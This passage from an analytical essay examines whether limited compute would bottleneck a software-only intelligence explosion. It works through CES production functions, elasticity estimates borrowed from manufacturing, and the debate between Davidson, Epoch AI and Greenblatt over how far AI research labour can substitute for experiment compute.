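None of these figures includes the separate cut for a fixed scale of hardware. Multiplying by that cut as well, a factor of 9/16, would lower the central figure to about 0.6. But if the compute term in the equation already covers the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware, applying both cuts in full would count the same effect twice. Nobody has data that could settle whether it does.

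### Where the measured gains came from

The table depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and estimates of that have been rising. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that some estimates of r assume training efficiency improves threefold each year, which is too low. The essay's best guess is now about tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and it predicts that this change will raise estimates of r several-fold. That looks too high, because r is a ratio of growth rates, and going from threefold to tenfold growth multiplies the growth rate by only 2.1 (log 10 divided by log 3). Doubling r would still offset much of the compute correction.

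The same essay gives a reason to think that the estimate of r is too high. Some software improvements save more compute the larger the training run, so measured efficiency can rise because companies train bigger models, even if researchers discover nothing new. Epoch AI's main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares a modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

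A 26-fold gain is 4.7 doublings, and a 20,000-fold gain is 14.3. If training runs had stayed at the smaller size, the same innovations would have produced only about a third as many doublings. If the same ratio applies to the tenfold figure, software would improve by a little over twofold a year at a constant scale, and r in the middle row of the table would fall from 1.7 to about 0.6.

I would treat that as a warning rather than an estimate.

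The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest gains come from extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The study also ran no experiments on improvements in data and left out post-training.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 paper by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, compute contributed to past progress both by helping researchers find the best ideas and by making those ideas more valuable. The August equation includes only the first effect.

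Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, partly because companies now train models on material that other models produce. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they record a big software gain that depended on a big training run. With a fixed supply of chips, a company couldn't keep training larger models to distill in the same way.

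Other improvements in data may need much less compute. AI researchers could filter training material more carefully or write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this might be enough to sustain an explosion. If these improvements do need less compute, α would be higher for data work than for designing new algorithms, and the right correction would depend on which kind of work ASARA mostly did.

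All of these corrections also assume that α stays the same after ASARA arrives. On Greenblatt's figures, compute per researcher has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, but ASARA would cut experiment compute per unit of labour 900-fold at once. An α estimated during that growth may be far too high after such a sudden drop.

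## What complementarity between labour and compute would do

The labour exponent α may well fall as AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, because a researcher with a long queue of untested ideas probably gains less from another assistant than a researcher with idle chips does. Economists call two inputs complements when a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. Forethought's April note examines the possibility of such a limit using a formula in which its strength can vary.

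### The production function and its ceiling

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Davidson uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one input is equally easy to replace with the other whatever the current mix. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, the function is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists usually apply this formula to machines and workers, with Y as the quantity of goods. Davidson uses Y for the pace of software progress. Labour and compute (K) both start at 1, so Y does too. K stays at 1 because nobody adds chips.

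The substitution parameter ρ is easiest to picture at −1, where the formula becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L). A project that takes one month of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments fits this formula. Ten times the labour cuts the thinking to three days, so the project takes 1.1 months instead of two and goes 1.8 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, the experiments would take a month, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

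For any negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the formula approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). This limit is the speed ceiling, the fastest pace that unlimited labour could reach on today's compute.

The formula divides by zero at ρ = 0, but its value approaches the square root of K × L as ρ gets close to 0. This is the blend of inputs that Davidson and Houlden use in August, with α at one half. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, without a ceiling.

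| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) | Speed ceiling | Labour needed to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 14,000 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 2.5 million |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 280 billion |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and economists can rarely measure an elasticity precisely enough to tell those two values apart. The last column, which isn't in Davidson's note, shows that a high ceiling is also a poor guide to the speed that a realistic amount of labour would reach. At an elasticity of 0.91 (ρ = −0.1), the company would need 280 billion times today's research labour to reach half the ceiling.

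Other models of an intelligence explosion use the same kind of function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to research compute and cognitive labour, as Davidson does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to the tasks that make up research, some of which only humans can do at first. Its author warns that the model therefore doesn't describe when a shortage of experiment compute could prevent an explosion.

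### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

Davidson answers an objection from Erdil and Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software-only explosion might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research, but they think research also needs data from experiments. They point out that, among the software fields with estimates, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. They add that one can't tell from this coincidence how far labour could make up for missing compute.

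Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they look at other parts of the economy. Their one numerical example is US manufacturing, where a study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They say a value of 0.7 would be enough to make a software explosion fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". They conclude that such an explosion is unlikely by default, although they consider the evidence too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

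Davidson tries to reconstruct the argument with the production function. He converts an elasticity of 0.7 to a ρ of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6 (without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5). With that ceiling, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Davidson has been told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. He isn't sure where Epoch's "less than an order of magnitude" comes from.

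Epoch cites a 2014 draft of the manufacturing study. The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.7, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, factories use about 7% more capital per worker.

They base their estimate on a census of more than 180,000 plants, comparing plants in the same industry but in parts of the country with different wages. Plants in high-wage areas use more capital relative to labour, and the size of this difference implies an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant. The elasticity for the whole sector is higher because a rise in wages also shifts sales towards plants that use less labour. When they let all the underlying estimates vary by year, the sector's elasticity falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007.

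The published range corresponds to ceilings between 2 and 5, and the 2007 figure corresponds to a ceiling of 2.3. So if AI research is like manufacturing, the newer estimates slightly strengthen Epoch's case.

The ceiling of 5 extrapolates from Oberfield and Raval's estimate for manufacturing by assuming that the elasticity stays the same when labour grows a thousandfold or a millionfold. Their estimate describes how the mix of capital and labour responds to a small change in relative prices, and they deliberately avoid assuming any formula for the sector as a whole. They also calculate that if technology has time to adapt to the new prices, the elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1, and at 1 there would be no ceiling.

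### Where acceleration ends

Complementarity weakens the effect of extra labour from the start, so progress can stop accelerating long before it nears the ceiling on its speed.

In the production function, a 1% rise in labour raises Y by L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ) percent. This is the labour exponent α, which now falls from one half towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, α is 0.39 once labour has grown tenfold, 0.28 once it has grown a hundredfold and 0.20 once it has grown a thousandfold.

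Neither the April note nor the August paper calculates what this does to acceleration, but the two can be combined. If Davidson's function replaces the blend of labour and compute in the August equation, r is still λα/β, so it falls in proportion to α. Starting from a value r₀, it becomes:

r = r₀ × 2L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ)

Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, which happens when labour has grown to:

L = (2r₀ − 1)^(1/|ρ|)

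AI labour grows in proportion to software, so this is also how many times better software gets before acceleration ends. The table shows this multiple for the August median (1.2), the top of the March range (2) and a value near the top of the August range (3).

| ρ | Acceleration ends at, r₀ = 1.2 | r₀ = 2 | r₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4× | 3× | 5× |
| −0.4 | 2.3× | 16× | 56× |
| −0.2 | 5.4× | 240× | 3,100× |
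| −0.15 | 9.4× | 1,500× | 46,000× |
| −0.1 | 29× | 59,000× | 9.8 million× |
| 0 | no end | no end | no end |

With r₀ at 1.2 and ρ at −0.2, acceleration ends before software has improved tenfold. By then, research input (Y in Davidson's function) has only slightly more than doubled, although its ceiling is 32. At ρ = −0.1, Y is 4.7 when acceleration ends, and its ceiling is 1,024. Limited compute therefore stops the acceleration long before research input nears its ceiling, so the ceilings alone greatly understate the effect of compute.

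These figures leave out the decline in r that Davidson and Houlden expect as software approaches its effective limits, which would end acceleration sooner. If r also falls linearly to zero over eleven orders of magnitude, as in their central case, acceleration at r₀ = 1.2 and ρ = −0.1 ends after a sevenfold improvement rather than a 29-fold one.

At the August median, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, there is little acceleration even when ρ is 0. The pace peaks at 2% above its starting level when ρ is −0.4, 4% above when ρ is −0.2 and 9% above when ρ is −0.1. The differences are larger later. Once software has improved a thousandfold, the pace is at 46% of its starting level for ρ = −0.4 and 73% for ρ = −0.2. For ρ = 0 it would be 141%, again leaving out the effective limits.

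Even a severe bottleneck wouldn't stop progress. When labour is so plentiful that more of it adds nothing, the pace changes only because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software then takes 2^β times as long as the last, or 19% longer at the August median for β.

The end of acceleration may also be what Epoch had in mind. Suppose the elasticity is exactly 0.7 and r starts at 1.4, Epoch's estimate for computer vision. By the formula, acceleration ends after software has improved about fourfold, and after less than a tenfold improvement for any starting r up to 1.8. That would explain a fizzle after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", which describes how far software improves rather than how fast. Davidson and Houlden read Epoch similarly in August, as sceptical that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

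Epoch AI doesn't show its calculation, so this is only a guess. If it's right, an argument that the speed ceiling must be high doesn't fully answer the objection. With r starting at 1.4 and a ceiling of 32, acceleration would still end after a 19-fold improvement.

### The first three orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based on how AI research differs from manufacturing. He argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference early in an explosion, when AI labour exceeds the human contribution by one to three orders of magnitude, but a big difference from about five orders of magnitude. Forethought's April note supports this with a chart of the pace at ρ = −0.2, −0.1 and −0.01. At ρ = −0.01 the ceiling is 2^100, so the function behaves almost exactly like one with no ceiling.

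The production function gives the following speeds, as multiples of the starting pace.

| Labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100× | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000× | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |

Davidson's claim holds for the first order of magnitude, where the pace is 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. By the third, the paces are 10 and 32. That gap is hard to call insignificant, though it is much smaller than the sixteenfold gap at five orders of magnitude. At that third order of magnitude, software that would double every month without a ceiling would take about three months to double at ρ = −0.2.

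The claim is weaker still when applied to acceleration. With ten times the labour, the speeds at ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 are almost the same, but at ρ = −0.2 an r that started at 1.2 has fallen to 0.93. Progress would be slowing down at ρ = −0.2 and speeding up at ρ = 0, and nobody could tell which was happening from the speed alone. After a thousandfold increase in labour at ρ = −0.2, r is down to 40% of its original value, so it would have to start at about 2.5 for progress still to be accelerating.

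The April ceilings also leave out duplicated work. The August equation applies the parallel-work exponent λ to the whole research input, so the ceiling on the pace becomes 2^(λ/|ρ|). With λ at 0.6, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, from 32 to 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 1,024 to 64 at ρ = −0.1. But if duplication only makes extra labour less effective, λ applies to labour alone. The ceilings then stay the same, and the company needs more labour to approach them.

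### What counts as one unit of labour

All these results depend on the date at which labour and compute are both set to 1. Because α now changes with the ratio between them, a value of r estimated at one ratio can't be used at another without adjustment.

Davidson measures AI labour relative to the human contribution and speed relative to today's, so in his version labour equals 1 before ASARA arrives. Under the August definition, ASARA immediately raises it to 900. On the first day, before the feedback loop had produced anything, labour would rise through almost all of the three orders of magnitude that he describes as the early stages.

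If r is 1.2 at today's ratio of labour to compute, it would be 0.81 on ASARA's first day at ρ = −0.1, 0.49 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.15 at ρ = −0.4. In all three cases, progress would jump to a higher speed and then slow down with every doubling. r would be above 1 after the jump only if ρ were above −0.05, which means an elasticity above 0.95. If r is 3 today, it would be 2.0 on the first day at ρ = −0.1 and 1.2 at ρ = −0.2, so progress would accelerate in both cases, but at ρ = −0.2 software would improve only about 3.5-fold before the acceleration ended.

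A slowdown that starts on the first day can still be gradual. With the August medians and ρ at −0.2, the first doubling after the jump would take about 9% longer than the previous doubling would have taken at the new speed. At ρ = −0.4, it would take 16% longer.

The alternative is to set labour to 1 on ASARA's first day. The table of where acceleration ends would then describe software improvement after ASARA, and Davidson's early stages would cover three further orders of magnitude. But labour today would then be 1/900, which would make the labour exponent 0.80 for ρ = −0.2 and 0.94 for ρ = −0.4, so today's companies would get very little from additional experiment compute. That's hard to reconcile with how much they spend on it, and with the labour exponent of about a third that budget shares suggest.

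Even with labour set to 1 today, using equal weights means assuming that, at the current mix, 1% more labour would speed up research as much as 1% more compute. More generally, if the compute exponent today is c, the ceiling is (1/c)^(1/|ρ|).

| ρ | Ceiling if c = 1/3 | c = 1/2 | c = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 59,000 | 1,024 | 58 |

For a company that spends twice as much on research compute as on researchers, c is about two-thirds. A ρ of −0.2 would then limit progress to less than eight times today's pace, which is lower than the limit in Davidson's table for that value. If c were only a third, a ρ of −0.4 would allow up to a sixteenfold speed-up, nearly three times the ceiling he derives from the manufacturing estimate.

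## The case that the bottleneck is weaker than in manufacturing

Davidson's range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, is higher than almost all the economic estimates he cites. In Forethought's April note he gives seven reasons, starting with the ones he considers least important. The early reasons are mostly grounds for distrusting estimates from other industries. The later ones are grounds for expecting AI research to depend less on chips than a factory depends on its machines. (One of these, that better software makes experiments cheaper, is really an argument that the scarce input isn't fixed at all.)

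### Estimates borrowed from factories

Elasticities are hard to estimate even in industries with good records, because economists rarely see one input change while everything else stays the same. Factories in high-wage cities, for example, may use more machinery per worker but may also make different products. Davidson concludes only that the economic estimates should get less weight. Such errors can go in either direction, so they widen the uncertainty about ρ without raising the estimate.

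In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves, and their results show how wide the uncertainty is. They looked at how much research compute per employee rose at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with chips should shift strongly towards chips when their price falls.

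Their estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean no ceiling. When they replaced total compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour alone adds nothing. Davidson's range corresponds to elasticities from 0.83 to 1, which lies between the two results and is more than two standard errors from either, even with the larger standard errors that allow for poor data.

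The data are poor. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of the compute used to train each company's known models, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A reader of the forum version, *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, pointed out that this implies about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion. The reply correctly noted that a constant proportional error wouldn't change the estimated elasticity, but one that varied with prices would. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive.

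Davidson's second reason is that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ, and that a ρ of 0 describes long-run economic growth well. He takes a possible explanation from a 2003 paper by the economist Chad Jones. A firm that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well with its existing machines and methods. Given time, it invents methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines, and the shortage of machines matters less. Similarly, an influx of AI researchers might achieve little because of limited compute until the company reorganised its research around them. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could complete this reorganisation in days or weeks rather than years or decades.

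There are two reasons to doubt the analogy. Over the long run, economies have mostly adapted to having more machines per worker, whereas ASARA would suddenly leave each researcher with far less compute. Reorganising AI research also takes research, which needs compute. To learn whether tiny experiments predict the results of large ones, a company has to run some large ones and compare. AIs that think faster can't shorten the large experiments, so "days or weeks" looks optimistic for any new method that needs testing at scale.

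Davidson concludes that values of ρ very close to 0 deserve to be taken as seriously as the values economists have estimated. This raises the average a little, but mostly it extends the range upwards.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he thinks came from Ryan Greenblatt, where infinitely many AIs do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. Labour could then in principle replace compute completely, though Davidson says this obviously isn't feasible. If an AI researcher needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to run and does one multiplication a second in its head, working through an experiment this way takes about 10¹⁵ times as much compute as running it directly.

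The third reason is that the economic estimates have to be extrapolated a long way, which Davidson calls "truly heroic". They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Over that range, the value of ρ barely affects output. Doubling labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. With a thousand times the labour, about what ASARA would bring on its first day, the same two values make progress 4.9 and 32 times as fast. Economists can tell the values apart more easily by studying how firms respond to prices, but only for mixes of inputs close to those firms already use.

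This also widens the uncertainty without raising the estimate, since replacing compute with labour might get harder as the mix becomes more extreme. The discussion of Whitfill and Wu's study raises the possibility that an explosion would begin while the elasticity was high and then fizzle once it fell below 1.

Forethought's returns parameter, r, has the same extrapolation problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the equation behind r was written for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, research labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. If extrapolating this far is a reason to reject the manufacturing estimate, it is equally a reason to doubt that r would stay constant.

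### Smarter and faster researchers

Economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when a firm adds more workers of the same kind. In an intelligence explosion, the AIs doing the research would also get smarter and think faster, and Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less than it limits the gains from adding more AIs. Human AI researchers have guessed how quickly a company staffed only by its best people would progress, and their guesses suggest that talent matters a great deal.

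Whether this is a reason to raise ρ depends on what the smarter researchers do. If each one does the work of ten ordinary researchers, the company has more labour but the ceiling stays the same. If they design experiments so well that the company learns five times as much from each one, that is equivalent to having five times the compute, and the ceiling rises fivefold. At ρ = −0.4, it would rise from 5.7 to 28, close to the ceiling for ρ = −0.2. Raising ρ is a workable approximation of this effect, but what matters is how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same chips.

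The argument is weakest at the start of Forethought's August scenario, when the AI copies are faster and more numerous than the people they replace but no smarter on average. Speeding up one researcher has an advantage over adding more, who can duplicate each other's work, but it doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

Past spending can't show how much speed and talent would help, because companies can't hire people who think 30 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers. They also say that including intelligence in the model could raise or lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

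For similar reasons, Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining researchers, AI and experiment compute. They propose measuring how much research speeds up when AI models improve, which doesn't require a formula. If experiment compute became a bottleneck, that speedup would shrink.

So this reason does favour a higher ρ, but nobody can say how much higher.

### Working backwards from a top speed

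Davidson bases his range mainly on a judgement about the speed ceiling. He imagines trillions of maximally superintelligent AI researchers starting work today on the existing chips. If ρ were −0.3, they could make software progress only ten times as fast as now, which he finds implausible. A ρ of −0.2 would allow a little over thirty times the current speed, and he finds any ceiling lower than that somewhat implausible too.

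He says he formed this view by thinking through what companies could do with abundant labour and by talking to AI researchers. Companies could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the system and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of a smaller experiment, and optimising everything in it would gain far less. These differences are a good reason to expect a higher ceiling in AI research than in manufacturing, but they don't show that the ceiling is 30 rather than 8.

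The reasoning is also circular if used to forecast speed. Davidson starts with a judgement about the maximum speed, converts it into a ρ and then uses that ρ to predict the speed of progress. The formula adds information only about speeds below the maximum, and those depend on choices that the judgement doesn't determine, such as compute's weight. A maximum of 30 implies a ρ of −0.2 with equal weights, but −0.12 if compute's weight is two-thirds and −0.32 if it is one-third.

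People may also have trouble imagining unlimited labour and picture a large but finite workforce instead, which makes a big difference. If a thousand times today's labour would make progress thirty times as fast, ρ is about −0.01; if only ten times as fast, ρ is about −0.2. So someone who expects the tenfold speed-up agrees with the bottom of Davidson's range, though they might not accept his claim about trillions of superintelligences.

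Davidson grants that a sceptic can "simply bite the bullet" and argue for a low maximum speed, and he thinks that position is worth exploring. Such a sceptic could accept every item on his list and still hold that the savings run out, because a company that has stopped wasting compute on bad ideas and oversized tests still has to test the good ideas. Davidson does not estimate how much compute the items would save, so the disagreement is between two intuitions, and the argument raises the estimate of ρ for people who share his intuition.

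### Several routes to better AI

When ρ is negative, output is limited by the weakest link, which here is compute. Davidson proposes thinking about the strongest link instead, because a company may have several routes to superintelligence and needs only one that doesn't depend on large amounts of compute. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, rely on scaffolding, or have AI systems generate data that improves their successors. Each route would have its own ρ, and the company would choose the route with the most favourable value.

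Suppose that a tenth of today's software progress comes from work with a ρ of 0, which might include scaffolding, and the rest from work with a ρ of −0.4, where compute limits progress. If both kinds of work get a thousand times the labour, total progress is between seven and eight times as fast as today, and more than half of it still comes from the compute-limited work. With 100,000 times the labour, progress is about 37 times as fast, and most of it comes from the work with a ρ of 0. Total progress therefore has no ceiling as long as one kind of work has none, but if that kind contributes only a small share today, labour has to grow enormously before it makes much difference.

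This assumes that the routes are alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens when they are parts of a whole. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, making one of them a thousand times as efficient reduces the total compute by less than half. Overall efficiency rises quickly while the easy part improves, then stalls until someone improves the hard part. Some parts can also improve only so much. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast.

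Davidson's judgement about top speed also relies on two of his routes, smaller experiments and better-designed ones, so they shouldn't count again. Scaffolding and self-generated data are new evidence, and they raise the estimate of ρ, mostly for the later stages of an explosion, if they can keep improving AI without relying on the compute-limited work.

### The lone researcher and the abacus

Greenblatt replied to the note by objecting to the formula, in which Davidson gives labour and compute equal weights at today's mix. Greenblatt thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if a little more labour helped as much as a little more compute, given how much faster compute has been growing.

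He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical AI company employee but thinks at a tenth of the speed. Someone in that world could apply a negative ρ and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. That conclusion is absurd, because real AI companies are already far more than four times as fast as he is. He also imagined a world where the companies have all their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The same reasoning would imply that modern chips could hardly speed up AI research there.

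Davidson answered that nobody in those worlds could sensibly start with equal weights. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so more chips would barely help him, and another researcher would barely help a company with an abacus. The production function supports this. If a company has 1,000 researchers today, Bob represents one ten-thousandth of its labour. With ρ at −0.4, 1% more compute would speed up his research by only about 0.02%, compared with 0.5% for the company.

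Davidson argued that neither researchers nor compute can be a hard limit yet, because AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute. He called equal weights for the two inputs roughly right.

The available figures are consistent with that. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would give labour a weight of 0.41. Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times as slowly once they had adapted, which gives labour a weight of 0.6. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips 1.18-fold, which gives labour a weight of 0.71. Equal weights are a fair compromise between these figures, but the ceiling depends heavily on which weight is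 used.

### Thirteen years of growing compute

Greenblatt's historical argument did more to change Davidson's mind. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The number of people working on frontier AI has varied by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude. Adjusted for quality and duplicated work, labour may have grown only a hundredfold. If compute and labour were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless at some point.

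The production function implies that the past would have looked strange. Suppose that the weights are equal today and that labour per unit of compute was 100,000 times as high in 2012.

| ρ | Labour exponent in 2012 | Gain in pace from doubling researchers in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| −0.2 | 0.09 | 6% |
| −0.1 | 0.24 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 41% |

A ρ of −0.4 implies that hiring AI researchers in 2012 was close to pointless. Greenblatt doubted this, and thought it obvious that more labour would have helped even three or four years earlier, when companies had a hundredth as much compute. He also noted that a negative ρ implies that companies will spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, which seems very false.

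Davidson called the argument pretty compelling and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2, at least for the simple model in which the scarce input is total compute. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because that number hasn't grown by anything like eight orders of magnitude.

This is the best evidence for Davidson's range, since it comes from AI research itself and covers a huge change in the mix of inputs. But it isn't independent of the elasticity of 2.58, because both rest on companies continuing to buy more compute as it got cheaper.

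The historical evidence also covers only one direction of change. Compute became abundant relative to labour over many years, and researchers found uses for it, whereas ASARA would suddenly make labour abundant relative to compute. The production function treats the two inputs symmetrically, so evidence about one kind of abundance applies to the other, but in reality they may differ. Greenblatt himself suggested an asymmetric model, in which more compute always speeds up research but the benefit of extra labour levels off at some multiple that doesn't depend on compute. He found it somewhat plausible, although it implies that if both inputs keep growing together, extra labour eventually becomes worthless. Davidson didn't think that implication was so wild. Past growth in compute can't show where the benefit of labour would level off, so a sceptic can adopt this model and still accept all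 of Greenblatt's historical evidence.

### The slow company

Greenblatt also argued against the idea that much more labour would help only a little. He imagined an AI company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times as slowly, the best of whom are about as good as OpenAI's typical technical employee. He guessed that this company might make progress ten times as slowly as OpenAI. If so, a company whose staff think ten times as fast as OpenAI's, and are all as good as its best, should make progress about ten times as fast, because it would be surprising if the benefits of better labour stopped at exactly the level of today's employees.

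In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) develop this into a comparison of three companies with the same total compute. SlowCorp has 800 mediocre researchers and one week. NormalCorp, which resembles a future AI company, has 4,000 researchers and a year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best hundred, and 50 years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves, and that AutomatedCorp would be around 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

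AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, not counting differences in quality. If labour and compute have equal weights and no work is duplicated, a 20-fold speed-up implies a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range. A tenfold speed-up, which Greenblatt treats as roughly the minimum, implies a ρ of about −0.24.

The argument depends on gains and losses being symmetrical, which is true of the production function only when ρ is 0. NormalCorp has 250 times as much labour as SlowCorp, again without counting quality. The table shows how the pace changes when a company's labour rises or falls by that factor.

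| ρ | Pace with 1/250 of the labour | Pace with 250 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 57 times slower | 4.4 times faster |
| −0.2 | 33 times slower | 7.6 times faster |
| −0.1 | 23 times slower | 11 times faster |
| 0 | 16 times slower | 16 times faster |

A sceptic with a ρ of −0.4 therefore expects SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only moderately well. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and Eth, give a shorter version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. A sceptic can agree with that too and still deny that ten times as many researchers would speed it up dramatically.

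The sceptic needs to explain why the gains should start to run out near today's level of labour. One explanation is that companies choose their mix of inputs. They hire people and buy chips until another dollar spent on either brings the same benefit, which would explain why both are useful now and a large excess of one would be less useful. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that companies can choose how many people to hire but can't pay for people who are much faster or much better. Biology sets the speed of human thought, independently of the supply of chips. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as humans could wrongly make the same argument about their own staff.

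Davidson replied that the aliens wouldn't be short of compute, because they wouldn't have time to write the code for the experiments their chips could run. Human researchers do complain about a shortage of compute, so their position is different. But he conceded that extra compute would probably help the aliens too, for example by letting them search automatically through many network designs. He added that evolution produced intelligence with almost no thought and an enormous number of trials. He thought the aliens were probably the best argument against even the version of the bottleneck based on large experiments, though not a devastating one.

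A commenter on the three companies raised a problem similar to Jones's account of reorganisation. SlowCorp has 625,000 advanced chips per researcher, and present methods of AI research are useless at that ratio. If the field had always been this short of labour, it would have automated far more of its experiments, and SlowCorp would do much better. The fair comparison is with a slow company that had years to adapt, but the commenter had no idea how fast that company would be. If it did much better than people first expect of SlowCorp, symmetry would imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

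### Experiments that must run one after another

Davidson himself raised a further limit that Greenblatt's historical argument doesn't affect. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each takes a minimum time and many have to happen in sequence, the number of successive experiments that fit into a day limits the pace of research, however many researchers and chips a company has. Even a ρ of exactly 0 between labour and compute wouldn't remove this limit.

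He sketched a formula in which the pace of progress grows with the logarithm of a constant plus research input, where research input is the square root of the product of labour and experiments. As an illustration, suppose the pace is proportional to log(1 + x), a slightly adjusted version of his formula in which x is research input and equals 1 today. With a tenth of today's research input, progress is about seven times slower. With ten times the input, it is 3.5 times faster. Making progress ten times faster takes about a thousand times the input, which requires about a million times the labour if the number of experiments stays fixed.

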